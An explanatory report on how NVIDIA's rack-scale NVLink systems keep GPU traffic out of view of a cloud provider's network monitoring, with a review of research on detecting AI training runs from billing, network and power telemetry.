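# What NVLink and rack-scale GPU systems hide from a cloud provider's network monitoring

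## The two networks in an AI cluster and what a cloud provider watches

Companies train and run large AI models on clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. A large model needs more memory and computation than one GPU can supply, so the GPUs divide the work and constantly pass intermediate results to one another over two networks. Inside a server or a rack, the GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct GPU-to-GPU link. Between racks, the data travels over InfiniBand or Ethernet, which data centers have long used to connect separate computers. Engineers call a group of GPUs connected by NVLink a scale-up domain, and the network between these domains the scale-out fabric.

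Many of these clusters belong to cloud providers, which operate the hardware and rent it to customers, or tenants. A tenant runs its own software and usually has no duty to tell the provider what that software computes. A provider that wants to know has to infer it from outside signals. Providers have usually monitored the scale-out fabric, because almost any large job had to send traffic across it when the typical scale-up domain was a server with 8 GPUs. NVIDIA's NVL72 racks expanded the domain to 72 GPUs, so some of the traffic that used to cross the fabric now stays inside the rack.

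Governments have taken an interest in whether a tenant is training a powerful new model or doing something else, such as inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Training gives a model most of its abilities, and it takes so much hardware that many developers rent it. In October 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to collect reports on very large training runs and to make US cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule for cloud providers, which included a know-your-customer duty to verify the identity of foreign customers. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. The know-your-customer duty also rests on an order from January 2021, but the department does not appear to have issued a final rule by December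 2026. Export controls give providers a narrower reason to care. In May 2025 the department warned companies that they may need a license if they know that advanced chips, including chips a cloud provider rents out, will train a model for a weapons program or a military-intelligence user in China or certain other countries. At the end of 2026, US providers therefore seem to have no general federal duty to detect training. Workload classification, which tries to tell training from other work by outside signals, matters mainly for possible future rules and for providers who want to know anyway.

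### One transfer inside the rack and one between racks

The GB200 NVL72, a rack from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation of chips, is a good example because NVIDIA (2025) published its wiring in a reference design for a cluster of these racks. The rack holds 18 compute trays and 9 switch trays. Each compute tray is a separate computer with 4 GPUs, 2 ordinary processors (CPUs), its own operating system and 4 network cards for traffic to other racks. Each switch tray holds 2 NVSwitches, the chips that connect NVLinks to one another, so the rack has 18 NVSwitches. Every GPU has 18 NVLinks, one to each NVSwitch.

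Suppose a GPU in the top tray has to place a block of numbers in the memory of a GPU in the bottom tray. The transfer goes like this:

1. Software has already mapped the second GPU's memory into the range of addresses that the first can use. The program on the first GPU simply writes to one of those addresses, much as it would write to its own memory.
2. The first GPU's hardware sends the write out through its NVLink ports. A large transfer can spread over all 18 links.
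3. The data leaves through connectors at the back of the tray and runs along cables inside the rack to the switch chips.
4. Each switch chip forwards its share to the port that leads to the second GPU.
5. The data runs back along the rack's cables to the second GPU, which stores it in memory.

A read works the same way, except that a request goes out and the data comes back. Two GPUs in the same tray also use this route, because all 18 of each GPU's links go to the switch trays.

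NVLink writes do not use a network card. A network card takes data out of one computer's memory, wraps it in packets addressed to another machine, and sends them over a cable to an InfiniBand or Ethernet switch. An NVLink write needs none of these steps, because its destination is a location in memory and the wires run from GPU to NVSwitch to GPU. The switch trays have a few ordinary network sockets on the front, but these are for managing the switches and do not carry GPU data. Switches in the scale-out fabric therefore cannot count NVLink traffic.

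Data sent to a GPU in another rack takes a longer route. It goes from the first GPU to a network card in the same tray, then to a leaf switch, the first switch that the rack's cards connect to. Next it goes to a spine switch, which joins the leaf switches of different racks, and down to a leaf switch that serves the other rack. From there it goes to a network card in the destination tray and into the second GPU's memory. In NVIDIA's design, each rack has four leaf switches, and the four cards in a tray each connect to a different one. Eight racks, or 576 GPUs, form a standard block. Traffic between blocks also passes through a third layer of core switches. The largest layout in the document has 128 racks and 9,216 GPUs.

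This longer route also uses a form of memory access, called remote direct memory access (RDMA). The network card on one machine copies data straight out of memory, and the card on the other machine writes it straight into memory, without either CPU handling it. The two transfers can look quite similar from the program's side, but they differ for a provider because the transfer between racks passes through at least five devices (two cards and three switches) that keep records as part of ordinary network management.

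### From 8 GPUs to 72

NVLink began as a way to speed up communication between GPUs in a single server. Before it, they communicated over PCI Express, the general-purpose connection for add-in cards. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the capacity of a 16-lane PCI Express 3.0 connection as about 16 gigabytes per second (GB/s), against 160 GB/s in both directions combined for the first version of NVLink. In early 8-GPU servers, NVLink connected the GPUs in a mesh that left some pairs without a direct connection. NVSwitch then gave every GPU in the server a path to every other.

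NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management*, a guide for cluster administrators, explains that NVLink connections used to stop at a single node (one computer), but NVLink switches now let several nodes share one domain. When NVLink stopped at the node, all traffic leaving the computer went through a network card, where the provider could count it. The 18 compute trays of an NVL72 are separate computers, but GPU traffic can travel between them without passing through a network card.

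If 72 GPUs are in nine 8-GPU servers, each GPU reaches 7 others over NVLink and the remaining 64 through the scale-out fabric, so 2,304 of the 2,556 possible pairs, or 90%, depend on the fabric. If the same 72 GPUs are in one NVL72 rack, no pair does. A tenant whose job fits in that rack can do all its GPU-to-GPU communication without using the scale-out fabric. The effect is weaker for a larger job. In a 576-GPU block, each GPU can reach 71 others over NVLink and 504 only through the fabric. These are counts of possible connections, and real jobs use some far more heavily than others.

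Storage traffic still uses a separate Ethernet network, which also handles management. Each compute tray in the NVIDIA design connects to it through two cards, in addition to the four that serve the scale-out fabric. This network carries training data in and checkpoints out. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's state that lets a run resume after a failure. NVIDIA notes that checkpoint files can be terabytes in size.

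Not every new GPU sits in a 72-GPU domain. An administrator can divide an NVL72 into smaller partitions, for example to separate tenants, although the default is a single partition with all 72 GPUs. NVIDIA also still sells 8-GPU servers. Its latest generation, Rubin, includes one called HGX Rubin NVL8, according to NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet. A provider may well operate both NVL72 systems and 8-GPU servers, and what it can see of the activity on each is very different.

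### How much faster the hidden network is

The speed gap between the two networks gives tenants a strong reason to keep their heaviest traffic inside the rack. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, a reference page from a chip research firm, lists 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth per GPU in each direction, plus one network card at 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s). At 8 bits to a byte, the card carries 50 GB/s each way, the same as a single NVLink. Each GPU therefore has 18 times as much bandwidth over NVLink as through its network card.

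NVIDIA advertises 1.8 terabytes per second (TB/s) for the same GPU, which adds both directions together. The network card's 50 GB/s covers only one direction, so dividing 1.8 TB/s by it gives 36 to 1, twice the true ratio. The card can send and receive at the same time, so counting both directions for each gives 1,800 to 100 GB/s, or 18 to 1.

The next rack, the GB300 NVL72, kept the same NVLink speed and doubled the network speed. NVIDIA's product page lists 130 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth for the whole rack, or about 1.8 TB/s for each of the 72 GPUs. That is 900 GB/s each way, as before. Each GPU now has 800 Gb/s of network bandwidth, or 100 GB/s each way, which lowers the ratio of NVLink to network bandwidth to 9 to 1.

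The newest rack is the Vera Rubin NVL72. It has begun shipping and is running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, according to TMTPost's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*, a Chinese news item on NVIDIA's November 2026 results. NVIDIA's current specifications give each GPU 3 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth and 0.45 TB/s of networking bandwidth, and a footnote marks the networking figure as bi-directional. The NVLink figure also counts both directions, since the June datasheet described an earlier target of 3.6 TB/s as double the Blackwell speed. Each GPU therefore has 1,500 GB/s each way inside the rack and 225 GB/s each way outside it, a ratio of about 6.7 to 1.

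However, the 225 GB/s probably includes some capacity outside the scale-out fabric. WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* lists 1.6 terabits per second of network card bandwidth per GPU, which is 200 GB/s each way. It also lists 800 Gb/s for the BlueField processor in each compute tray, the successor to the cards that handled storage and management in the GB200. Shared among four GPUs, that adds 25 GB/s each, for a total of exactly 225. If this reading is right, the relevant ratio for traffic between GPUs is 1,500 to 200, or 7.5 to 1.

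| Rack | NVLink per GPU, each way | Scale-out fabric per GPU, each way | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 900 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 18 to 1 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 900 GB/s | 100 GB/s | 9 to 1 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 1,500 GB/s | 200 GB/s | 7.5 to 1 |

Older figures for Vera Rubin are still in circulation. In October 2026, Amir (2026) reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* that NVIDIA had edited the specifications. According to a Hungarian report, PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, NVLink bandwidth for the whole rack fell from 260 to 216 TB/s, while networking bandwidth rose from 28.8 to 32.4 TB/s. The rise of 3.6 TB/s matches the two-way capacity of the rack's 18 BlueField processors, so NVIDIA seems to have changed what it counts rather than made the fabric faster. The June datasheet also counts bandwidth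 inconsistently. Its networking figure for the NVL72 adds both directions, but its figure for the Vera Rubin NVL4, a 4-GPU product, counts only one.

The ratio has fallen from 18 to 1 with the GB200 to 7.5 to 1, but this does not make more traffic visible to the provider, because a job that fits in 72 GPUs still doesn't need to send traffic outside the rack. These ratios compare peak capacities. The share of a job's traffic that crosses each network depends on how the tenant has divided the work.

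### Four ways to divide a training job

Large training runs can occupy a cluster for weeks. Duan and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3, which took about 54 days on roughly 16,000 GPUs, or enough to fill more than 200 NVL72 racks. There are four common methods of dividing such a job, and developers usually combine several of them:

- Data parallelism gives each GPU, or each group of GPUs, a full copy of the model and a different share of the training examples. Once per training step the copies combine their gradients, the corrections that each has computed for the model's weights, and the volume grows with the size of the model.
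- Tensor parallelism cuts the large matrices inside each layer of the model into pieces and gives each GPU one piece. The GPUs have to add up their partial results several times in every layer, both on the way forward through the model and on the way back.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a run of consecutive layers, like stations on an assembly line. Each GPU sends its output to the next once for every small batch of examples and later receives gradients for that output, so the volume is fairly modest.
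- Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only a few of many sub-networks called experts, and it places those experts on different GPUs. At every such layer each GPU sends its tokens to the GPUs that hold the right experts and gets the results back, so nearly every GPU in the group exchanges data with every other.

A collective is an operation in which all the GPUs in a group exchange or sum data. Data parallelism typically exchanges gradients through an all-reduce, a collective that adds up numbers from every GPU and gives each of them the total. Tensor parallelism often uses all-reduces too, but on other data and far more frequently. One widely used scheme needs four per layer for every small batch, or 320 for a model with 80 layers. Data parallelism combines gradients once per training step, however many small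 batches the step contains.

This difference in frequency largely determines which network carries which traffic. In a cluster of 8-GPU servers, it made sense to keep tensor parallelism inside the server and send the gradient exchange and pipeline traffic over the scale-out fabric. Crossing the fabric can be slow. Duan and colleagues cite a case in which the gradient exchange took more than 90% of training time. With 72 GPUs on NVLink, a developer can widen the tensor-parallel groups, move the expert traffic inside the rack, or keep some of the gradient exchange there.

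Expert parallelism is perhaps the clearest case of traffic that moved onto NVLink. SemiAnalysis, writing about inference, points out that a GB200 rack can spread expert layers over dozens of GPUs without crossing InfiniBand or Ethernet. NVIDIA, also writing about inference in a blog post on Vera Rubin, calls all-to-all communication a critical requirement for running the DeepSeek-R1 model at scale. Tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism all occur in inference as well as training, since a finished model may also be too large for one GPU, so their presence alone doesn't show that a cluster is training. Of the traffic in the list above, only the exchange of gradients is specific to training, because copies of a finished model serving different users have no gradients to combine.

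### What fabric monitoring records

Providers monitor their networks mainly to keep them working. Their most basic records are port counters, which are running totals of the bytes, packets and errors on each port of a switch or network card. Software reads each counter at intervals and calculates the average rate from the difference between readings. If a 400 Gb/s port carries 100 GB in ten seconds, the average is 10 GB/s, or a fifth of its capacity. The port may have run steadily at that rate, or it may have run at full capacity for two seconds and been idle for eight. Readings every ten seconds cannot distinguish these cases, although a regular pattern of bursts and pauses might suggest training.

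NVIDIA's introduction to telemetry for its Spectrum-X Ethernet products describes finer readings. Traditional polling takes measurements every few seconds or minutes, but many faults come and go within milliseconds, so newer equipment streams measurements continuously. The same post describes a second type of record, signs of congestion and loss. Switches and network cards can count the packets they resent, the packets they marked for rerouting, and corrupted symbols on a cable. In one test on NVIDIA's Israel-1 supercomputer, a language-model job that should have used the full bandwidth showed sharp, irregular drops. The network cards reported many retransmissions, switch data showed the errors were at one port on a spine switch, and the bandwidth recovered once engineers disabled that port.

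That example suggests that a provider might be able to follow the rhythm of a job from outside, but NVIDIA's engineers had data that a provider may lack. Their dashboard combined measurements from the switches with others from the GPUs, the host computers and the job scheduler. A tenant that rents whole machines often controls the operating system and the scheduler itself. According to the post, a healthy Spectrum-X fabric spreads traffic evenly over the links between leaf and spine switches. Each of these links therefore carries a mix of many transfers, so the leaf ports connected to a tenant's network cards are probably more informative.

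Flow records, a third type, show which machine sends to which, while port counters give only totals for a cable. A switch using a sampling tool such as sFlow copies the headers of perhaps one packet in several thousand. A switch using NetFlow or a similar tool keeps a summary of each conversation, with the two addresses, the port numbers and the number of bytes. Network operators have used these tools for decades to find out who uses their networks and for what. The tools work poorly on traffic between GPUs, for reasons that depend on where the tool runs and on the kind of fabric.

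Tools on the host computer watch packets as the operating system handles them. With RDMA, the network card moves data between memory and the network without the operating system, so these tools can report an almost idle connection while the card runs at full speed. On an InfiniBand fabric, RDMA traffic normally has no IP addresses or port numbers for a NetFlow record to list. Administrators rely instead on NVIDIA's Unified Fabric Manager, which shows traffic, errors, alarms, and the speed and status of every port. On Ethernet, RDMA travels inside ordinary IP packets, so a switch can sample it, but all of it goes to the same standard port number. A typical flow record shows that two machines exchanged a large volume of RDMA data, but it doesn't separate one RDMA connection from another or a read from a write. Those details are in fields deeper in the packet that most flow tools do not read.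 Sampling one packet in thousands also makes short bursts harder to time.

None of these methods captures the contents of the traffic, such as whether a gigabyte held gradients or tokens, so a provider has to infer the kind of job from volume, timing and which machines send data to which. Better telemetry on the fabric would improve those inferences, but only for data that reaches a network card. NVLink has a separate management system, NMX, which collects telemetry from the switch trays. Whether a provider can use it depends on who controls those switches. A provider who watches only the scale-out fabric of a GB200 rack gets readings from the rack's 72 network cards but not from its 1,296 NVLinks.

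## Four views on whether rack-scale systems hide training

Little published work seems to address directly whether a rack like the NVL72 hides training from a cloud provider. Most of the relevant arguments come from research on related problems, such as how states could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty, or how regulators could enlist cloud providers to enforce rules. Nobody disputes that NVLink traffic bypasses the scale-out fabric, but researchers hold at least four views on how much visibility a provider loses as a result.

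### A monitor outside the rack sees too little

The most pessimistic view starts from the fact that a device can only record data that passes through it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, apply this to network taps, which copy or fingerprint the data on a link. A tap close to the chip, on a GPU's connections to its memory or on NVLink and NVSwitch, would capture the most, but it would be very hard to build because these links are proprietary and carry terabytes per second. Taps further out, on network cards, InfiniBand links or switches, would be easier to build but would capture a smaller portion of the communication between chips. Baker and colleagues warn that this "lower visibility" may limit the value of outer taps, and suggest that they might work better as a supplement to another check, in which an inspector re-runs samples of the declared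 work, than as a guarantee on their own.

The same limit applies to equipment that providers already own. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that network cards and switches receive information only about devices directly connected to them.

Baker and colleagues name NVLink but do not discuss its growth from 8 GPUs to 72. That growth strengthens their argument. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a technical paper that is not about governance, cautions that its measurements on 8-GPU servers are not directly comparable with results from an NVL72, because the rack keeps much larger parallel groups on NVLink. Developers arrange their jobs this way for speed, so a provider can lose sight of traffic even if no tenant is trying to hide anything.

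The scale-up domain may also keep growing. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, surveyed eleven families of interconnects. They define a scale-up system by its performance (high bandwidth and low, predictable delay) rather than by a fixed number of chips, and say it may extend across several racks. They attribute the demand for larger domains to models that have outgrown a single server and to forms of parallelism that are sensitive to delay. If they are right, a provider that watches only the scale-out fabric will see a shrinking share of the traffic.

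However, Baker and colleagues addressed a harder task than a provider's. Their inspector has to confirm that a data center ran only the work its operator declared, even if the operator is a state determined to cheat. A provider that only wants to tell training from inference needs less evidence. Baker and colleagues also focused on projects that use thousands of chips for months, and a single job of that size has to send some traffic between NVL72 racks.

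Petrie and Aarne (2025) are more optimistic about the network. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, they propose devices that would let developers prove what their chips have been doing. They discuss the NVL72 by name, yet they call network cards "well situated" to observe work that involves many chips, because the cards are on the main path between nodes. In an NVL72, this holds only for jobs that extend beyond the rack. Petrie and Aarne also note that a card can read GPU memory directly, so a modified card might not have to rely on passing traffic. That would be much more intrusive than reading a port counter.

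### Large runs leave other traces

A second group of researchers thinks a provider doesn't need to see most of the traffic. Heim, Fist and colleagues gave the fullest version of this argument in *Governing Through the Cloud*, published in March 2024, before any NVL72 rack was in service. They judged workload classification "likely feasible" for large-scale inference and large-scale pre-training, the main stage of training.

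Heim and colleagues argue that very few customers rent enough hardware to train a leading model, so a provider can ignore nearly all of the others. A customer who asks for tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network is much more likely than most to be planning a large training run. The provider can ask that customer to declare what the hardware is for and then check the declaration against technical data. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to keep its chips busy at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in patterns that match the different forms of parallelism, and have little contact with the internet. If the data do not match the declaration, or the classifier's result is uncertain, the provider investigates further.

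Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues in interviews that they already often collect this data to understand and optimize their services. The table below condenses the paper's list of what a provider could observe.

| Data | What it may reveal | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips requested | Whether a large run is possible | Yes | Very hard or impossible |
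| Hours of use | An upper limit on the size of a run | Yes, for billing | Very hard or impossible |
| Power draw | Amount of computation, perhaps training or inference | Some do | Yes, at substantial cost |
| Network bandwidth between servers | Type of work and amount of computation | Some do | Yes, perhaps at substantial cost |
| Network bandwidth within servers | Type of work and amount of computation | Some do | Yes, perhaps at substantial cost |
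| Use of chip cores and memory bandwidth | Steady for training, usually variable for inference | Yes, but difficult if the customer runs all the software | Yes, perhaps at substantial cost |
| Counts of operations by numerical precision | AI or scientific computing, amount of computation | Possibly, but unusual for a single customer | Yes, perhaps at moderate cost |
| Changes to model weights in memory | Whether the model is learning | Not currently possible | Difficult |
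| Training settings and dataset | Details of the model and its training | Only with the customer's consent | Unclear |

The first two rows do not depend on any network. Billing records show that a tenant rents 10,000 GPUs whether its data travels over NVLink or InfiniBand. The network rows fit newer hardware less well. Heim and colleagues separated traffic within servers from traffic between them, but a provider that measures "bandwidth between servers" at the network cards of an NVL72 will miss the data that compute trays exchange over NVLink.

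Heim and colleagues had their own doubts about classifiers. Researchers had reported high accuracy, but mostly on jobs they ran themselves on a small range of hardware. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They warned that the signs of training would shift with new algorithms and hardware, and the NVL72 is arguably an example. Customers might also disguise a run or split it among several providers. Heim and colleagues thought that disguising a run would waste computing time, and that the expense might deter many customers when a run costs tens of millions of dollars.

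Later work mostly keeps this view but qualifies it. The first two views share an author, since Heim also co-wrote the 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues, and they differ mainly in how much proof the observer needs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) supports the premise that large training runs must extend beyond one rack. It notes that developers typically spread training over thousands of chips, and concludes that tight limits on bandwidth between groups of about a hundred chips might be enough to prevent large runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still holds that classification can separate training from inference, but warns that this may become harder as the two converge.

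Switch byte counters also have practical limits. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster used for developing language models, found that these counters could not show which job had produced the traffic, because they combined all the traffic in that part of the cluster. They were also read only once a minute, which smoothed out bursts shorter than a second. A provider that knows which ports serve which tenant could avoid some of the confusion, but it would still struggle to separate jobs run by the same tenant.

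### The NVLink switches keep records too

On the third view, the traffic has moved from one set of switches to another, and a provider only needs to read the new ones. The move might even make monitoring easier, because the NVSwitches of an NVL72 are no longer inside the machines that run the tenant's software, so the rack's operator may be able to read them without entering those machines.

This view is implicit in documents that NVIDIA wrote for cloud operators. NVIDIA's *Telemetry Requirements* tells partners that supply capacity to DGX Cloud, NVIDIA's own cloud service, to deliver telemetry from the NVSwitch fabric on GB200 and later systems. NVIDIA presumably thinks operators can obtain this data. The telemetry is meant for running the clusters, and the document makes no claim about governance or detecting training. The idea that a provider could use such records to recognize a training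 run is an inference from what NVIDIA asks for.

Governance research offers some indirect support. Heim and colleagues already assumed in their list that a provider could measure bandwidth within servers. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that classification could use readings from AI chips or from other devices such as network switches. They do not say whether they mean NVSwitches, and their only direct comment on NVLink in this context is about encrypting it.

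O'Gara and colleagues also raise a problem with relying on management software to verify which chips belong to a cluster. They say that such software may be the easiest source for a friendly actor, but that it is unclear whether anyone could secure it cheaply against tampering. A provider is in a better position than an outside inspector because it wants the true readings. It loses that advantage if it gives the tenant control of the switches along with the rest of the rack.

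### The chip is a better place to look than the network

On the fourth view, the growth of NVLink is largely irrelevant, because a GPU's built-in sensors report its power draw and memory use whichever network carries its data. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue that these readings are enough to distinguish training from other work, and they report high accuracy even against most of the disguises they tried.

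Their theoretical argument is based on energy. To train on a batch of text, a model first processes it, as in inference, and then works backward to compute how each weight should change. The backward step takes about twice as much computation as the first step, so training on a given number of tokens needs roughly three times the energy of inference. A tenant can spread that energy use over time or mix training with other work, but it can't avoid the backward step if it trains the model in the usual way. A provider doesn't normally know how many tokens a tenant has processed, so this argument isn't enough on its own. The classifier also relies on patterns over time.

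None of the nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari use measures NVLink. They say their classifier still learned to recognize NVLink traffic patterns in training on several GPUs, presumably because that traffic affects the nine readings, and that measuring NVLink throughput directly would add information. They tested machines with up to 8 GPUs, so their paper does not directly address an NVL72. They also assume that a tenant controls its own programs but not the operating system, and a tenant that rents whole machines may well control both.

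Several researchers have tried to avoid that weakness by measuring electricity from outside the GPU. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used an external probe on a single H200 GPU and found that the weight update made training particularly recognizable. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, fitted a model only to the work that the operator had declared, so the monitor flags anything unfamiliar and needs no examples of forbidden training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the regular rhythm of training in a whole facility's power use, although equipment between the chips and the meter can filter that rhythm out.

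Petrie and Aarne's argument against relying on the chip is that a monitor has to understand how data flows between chips, because each chip in isolation may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest that this is too pessimistic about recognizing training, but it is a good point about judging the size of a training run. Readings from 10,000 GPUs might show that all of them are training without showing whether they are training one very large model or hundreds of small ones. That difference mattered under the 2023 executive order, whose reporting rule applied to single runs. Heim and colleagues note that traffic between machines is a sign that the machines are working on the same job, even if the provider cannot tell what kind of job it is. A provider that stopped monitoring the network would lose that evidence.

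In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves the data center, instead of monitoring the chips or the network between racks. The aim is to stop an operator from secretly taking out the results of undeclared work. They acknowledge that this would not directly prevent the work itself, and suggest taps on the internal network as an additional defense.

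### Where the views disagree on the facts

Some of the disagreement is about how much certainty a provider or regulator needs, which no measurement can settle. The rest depends on questions of fact:

- How much of a training job's traffic stays on NVLink? The case for pessimism is strongest if nearly all of it does, and much weaker if the gradient exchange still sends large volumes between racks.
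- Can a provider recognize training from the traffic that remains? Heim and colleagues rely on patterns as well as volume, so a small but regular exchange might be enough, provided that the counters are fast enough to show it.
- How much training can a tenant do within one scale-up domain? If a single rack, or a future domain of several racks, can train a model that regulators care about, the scale-out fabric may carry no sign of the run.
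- Who controls the NVLink switches, and what do they record? NVIDIA's requirements show that operators can collect some telemetry, but not that every provider has access to it or that it is detailed enough to identify training.
- Do the results from GPU and power readings hold in a 72-GPU rack, and can the provider trust the readings when the tenant runs the operating system?
- Will training and inference continue to look different? Classifiers depend on this whether they use network data or power, so better access to the NVLink switches would not help much if the difference disappeared.

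## How much training traffic stays inside the rack

When a large training job runs on NVL72 racks, probably all but a few percent of the data its GPUs exchange stays on NVLink. This estimate comes mainly from calculation, because companies often publish how they divided a job among GPUs but rarely how many bytes crossed each network. The available measurements fit the calculation, but they also suggest that the scale-out fabric still carries a lot of data.

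### A calculation from model settings

Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues (2023) argued in *Rail-only* that companies could train large language models on cheaper networks. The paper first appeared before NVIDIA announced the NVL72. To make their case, they worked out which GPUs need to exchange data. They calculated, rather than measured, how many bytes each form of parallelism would send in one training step, using published settings for GPT-style models with 146 billion to 1 trillion weights. Those settings included how the developers had divided each model among GPUs.

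The analysis starts with clusters of 8-GPU servers, the largest of which has 3,072 GPUs. In these layouts, each tensor-parallel group fits inside one server, and tensor parallelism accounts for more than 75% of all bytes. For the largest model, GPUs in the same server exchange up to about 300 GB per pair, while pairs in different servers exchange only about 6 GB. Over 99% of possible pairs exchange nothing. A provider watching the fabric therefore missed most of the traffic even when scale-up domains had only 8 GPUs. It could still observe the whole gradient exchange, because these layouts put every copy of the same weights in a different server.

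Wang and colleagues then repeated the calculation for the trillion-weight model on 4,096 GPUs in 16 DGX GH200 systems, an earlier NVIDIA design with much larger domains of 256 GPUs connected by NVLink. Gradient traffic on the fabric falls to 0.8% of all bytes. Each group that combines gradients has 64 GPUs, 32 in each of two domains, and NVLink carries about 98% of the data they exchange.

The 0.8% excludes some traffic on the fabric. With 64 copies of the model on 4,096 GPUs, each copy occupies 64 GPUs, only 8 of them in any one domain. Each copy must therefore also send other data between domains, presumably pipeline traffic.

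Wang and colleagues checked a related model of training speed against published results from real runs. Their estimate of GPU utilization was off by 1.8% for the trillion-weight model and 10.8% for a model with 22 billion weights. This supports their general approach, but the check covered only training time on 8-GPU servers. It did not test the byte counts or large domains. The traffic calculation also assumes an efficient layout. A tenant who divided the work badly, or who wanted to create misleading traffic, could send much more over the fabric.

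### How GPUs combine gradients across racks

The gradient exchange can use both networks because of a method called a hierarchical collective, which adds up as much as possible over NVLink before sending anything between racks. Suppose that a job uses 64 racks of 72 GPUs, and that every GPU holds a full copy of the model and has computed its own gradients. The exchange has four phases:

1. The GPUs in each rack divide the gradients into 72 slices, one for each GPU. Every GPU sends its numbers for a slice to the GPU in charge of that slice, which adds them up. The rack now holds one set of totals, spread over its 72 GPUs.
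2. Each GPU combines its slice with those of the GPUs in the same position in the other 63 racks. These 64 GPUs divide the slice into 64 pieces, and each adds up one piece. This is the first phase that uses the fabric.
3. The same 64 GPUs send one another their finished pieces, again over the fabric, until each has the final version of the whole slice.
4. Each GPU sends its finished slice to the other 71 GPUs in its rack over NVLink, so that every GPU has all the final gradients.

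Xu and colleagues describe the same order for training across several domains: combine within each domain, synchronize between domains, then distribute the result within each domain. In some software, each GPU uses its finished piece of the gradients to update the corresponding weights before phase 3, then sends out the new weights instead. The volume is similar if the weights and gradients use the same number of bytes.

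During phases 2 and 3, a GPU exchanges data only with GPUs in the same position in other racks. Network engineers call a set of GPUs like this a rail. In *Rail-only*, Wang and colleagues proposed removing the spine switches that connect different rails, since well-organized training hardly uses them.

### The share that crosses the fabric

The paper's equation for the time this takes also gives the number of bytes on each network. Let D be the size of one full set of gradients, x the number of participating GPUs in each domain, and y the number of domains. In phases 3 and 4, each GPU transfers:

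- (y − 1)D/(xy) over the fabric
- (x − 1)D/x over NVLink

Phases 1 and 2 move the same amounts in reverse, so they don't change the proportions. Multiplying both amounts by xy/D gives y − 1 for the fabric and xy − y for NVLink, which add up to xy − 1. The fabric's share of the gradient traffic is therefore:

(y − 1)/(xy − 1)

This agrees with the result for the DGX GH200. With 32 participating GPUs in each of two domains, the formula gives 1/63, or 1.6%, which rounds to the paper's 2%.

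A job with 4,608 GPUs fills 576 8-GPU servers or 64 NVL72 racks. With the servers, 575/4,607 of the gradient traffic (12.5%) crosses the fabric, compared with 63/4,607 (1.4%) with the racks. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (Devraj, Bowen and Singh, 2026) mentions two larger domains, which are also in the table below. Huawei's CloudMatrix connects 384 AI processors, and NVIDIA plans domains of 1,152 GPUs. The last column assumes a model with 8 billion weights and 2 bytes per gradient, so D is 16 GB.

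| GPUs per domain | Number of domains | Gradient traffic on the fabric | Data on the fabric per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 576 | 12.5% | 18.4 TB |
| 72 | 64 | 1.4% | 2.0 TB |
| 384 | 12 | 0.24% | 0.35 TB |
| 1,152 | 4 | 0.07% | 0.10 TB |

Total traffic between domains is about nine times lower with NVL72 racks than with 8-GPU servers, because there are 64 domains instead of 576. The amount that leaves each domain hardly changes. A rack sends out 63/64 of a full set of gradients, or 15.75 GB, in each of phases 2 and 3, while an 8-GPU server sends out 575/576 of a set in each. The rack spreads its output over 72 network cards instead of 8, so each card sends about 0.4 GB per exchange instead of 4 GB.

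The percentages depend heavily on the layout, because x counts only the GPUs that combine gradients for the same weights. If the developer of the 4,608-GPU job splits each copy of the model over 8 GPUs with tensor parallelism, an 8-GPU server holds one copy, so x is 1 and all the gradient traffic crosses the fabric. An NVL72 rack holds nine copies, so x is 9 and 63/575 of the gradient traffic, or 11%, crosses the fabric. The total on the fabric falls about ninefold because each rack sends out one set of gradients instead of the nine that separate servers would send.

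Small jobs can keep a high share of their training traffic inside the rack. *Leveraging high-speed, rack-scale GPU interconnect with NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, a technical post by the cloud provider Nebius, describes a layout for a model with 340 billion weights on 128 GPUs in two racks. The layout combines 8-way tensor parallelism, four pipeline stages and four copies of the model. If each rack holds two complete copies, a third of the gradient traffic has to cross between the racks.

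Even then, gradients may be a small part of the job's total traffic, since the copies synchronize only once per weight update, as *The Life of a Token* (2026) notes. Tensor-parallel traffic grows with the number of tokens, while gradient traffic depends on the size of the model. If a developer doubles the tokens per update, the NVLink traffic from tensor parallelism doubles and the gradient traffic stays the same.

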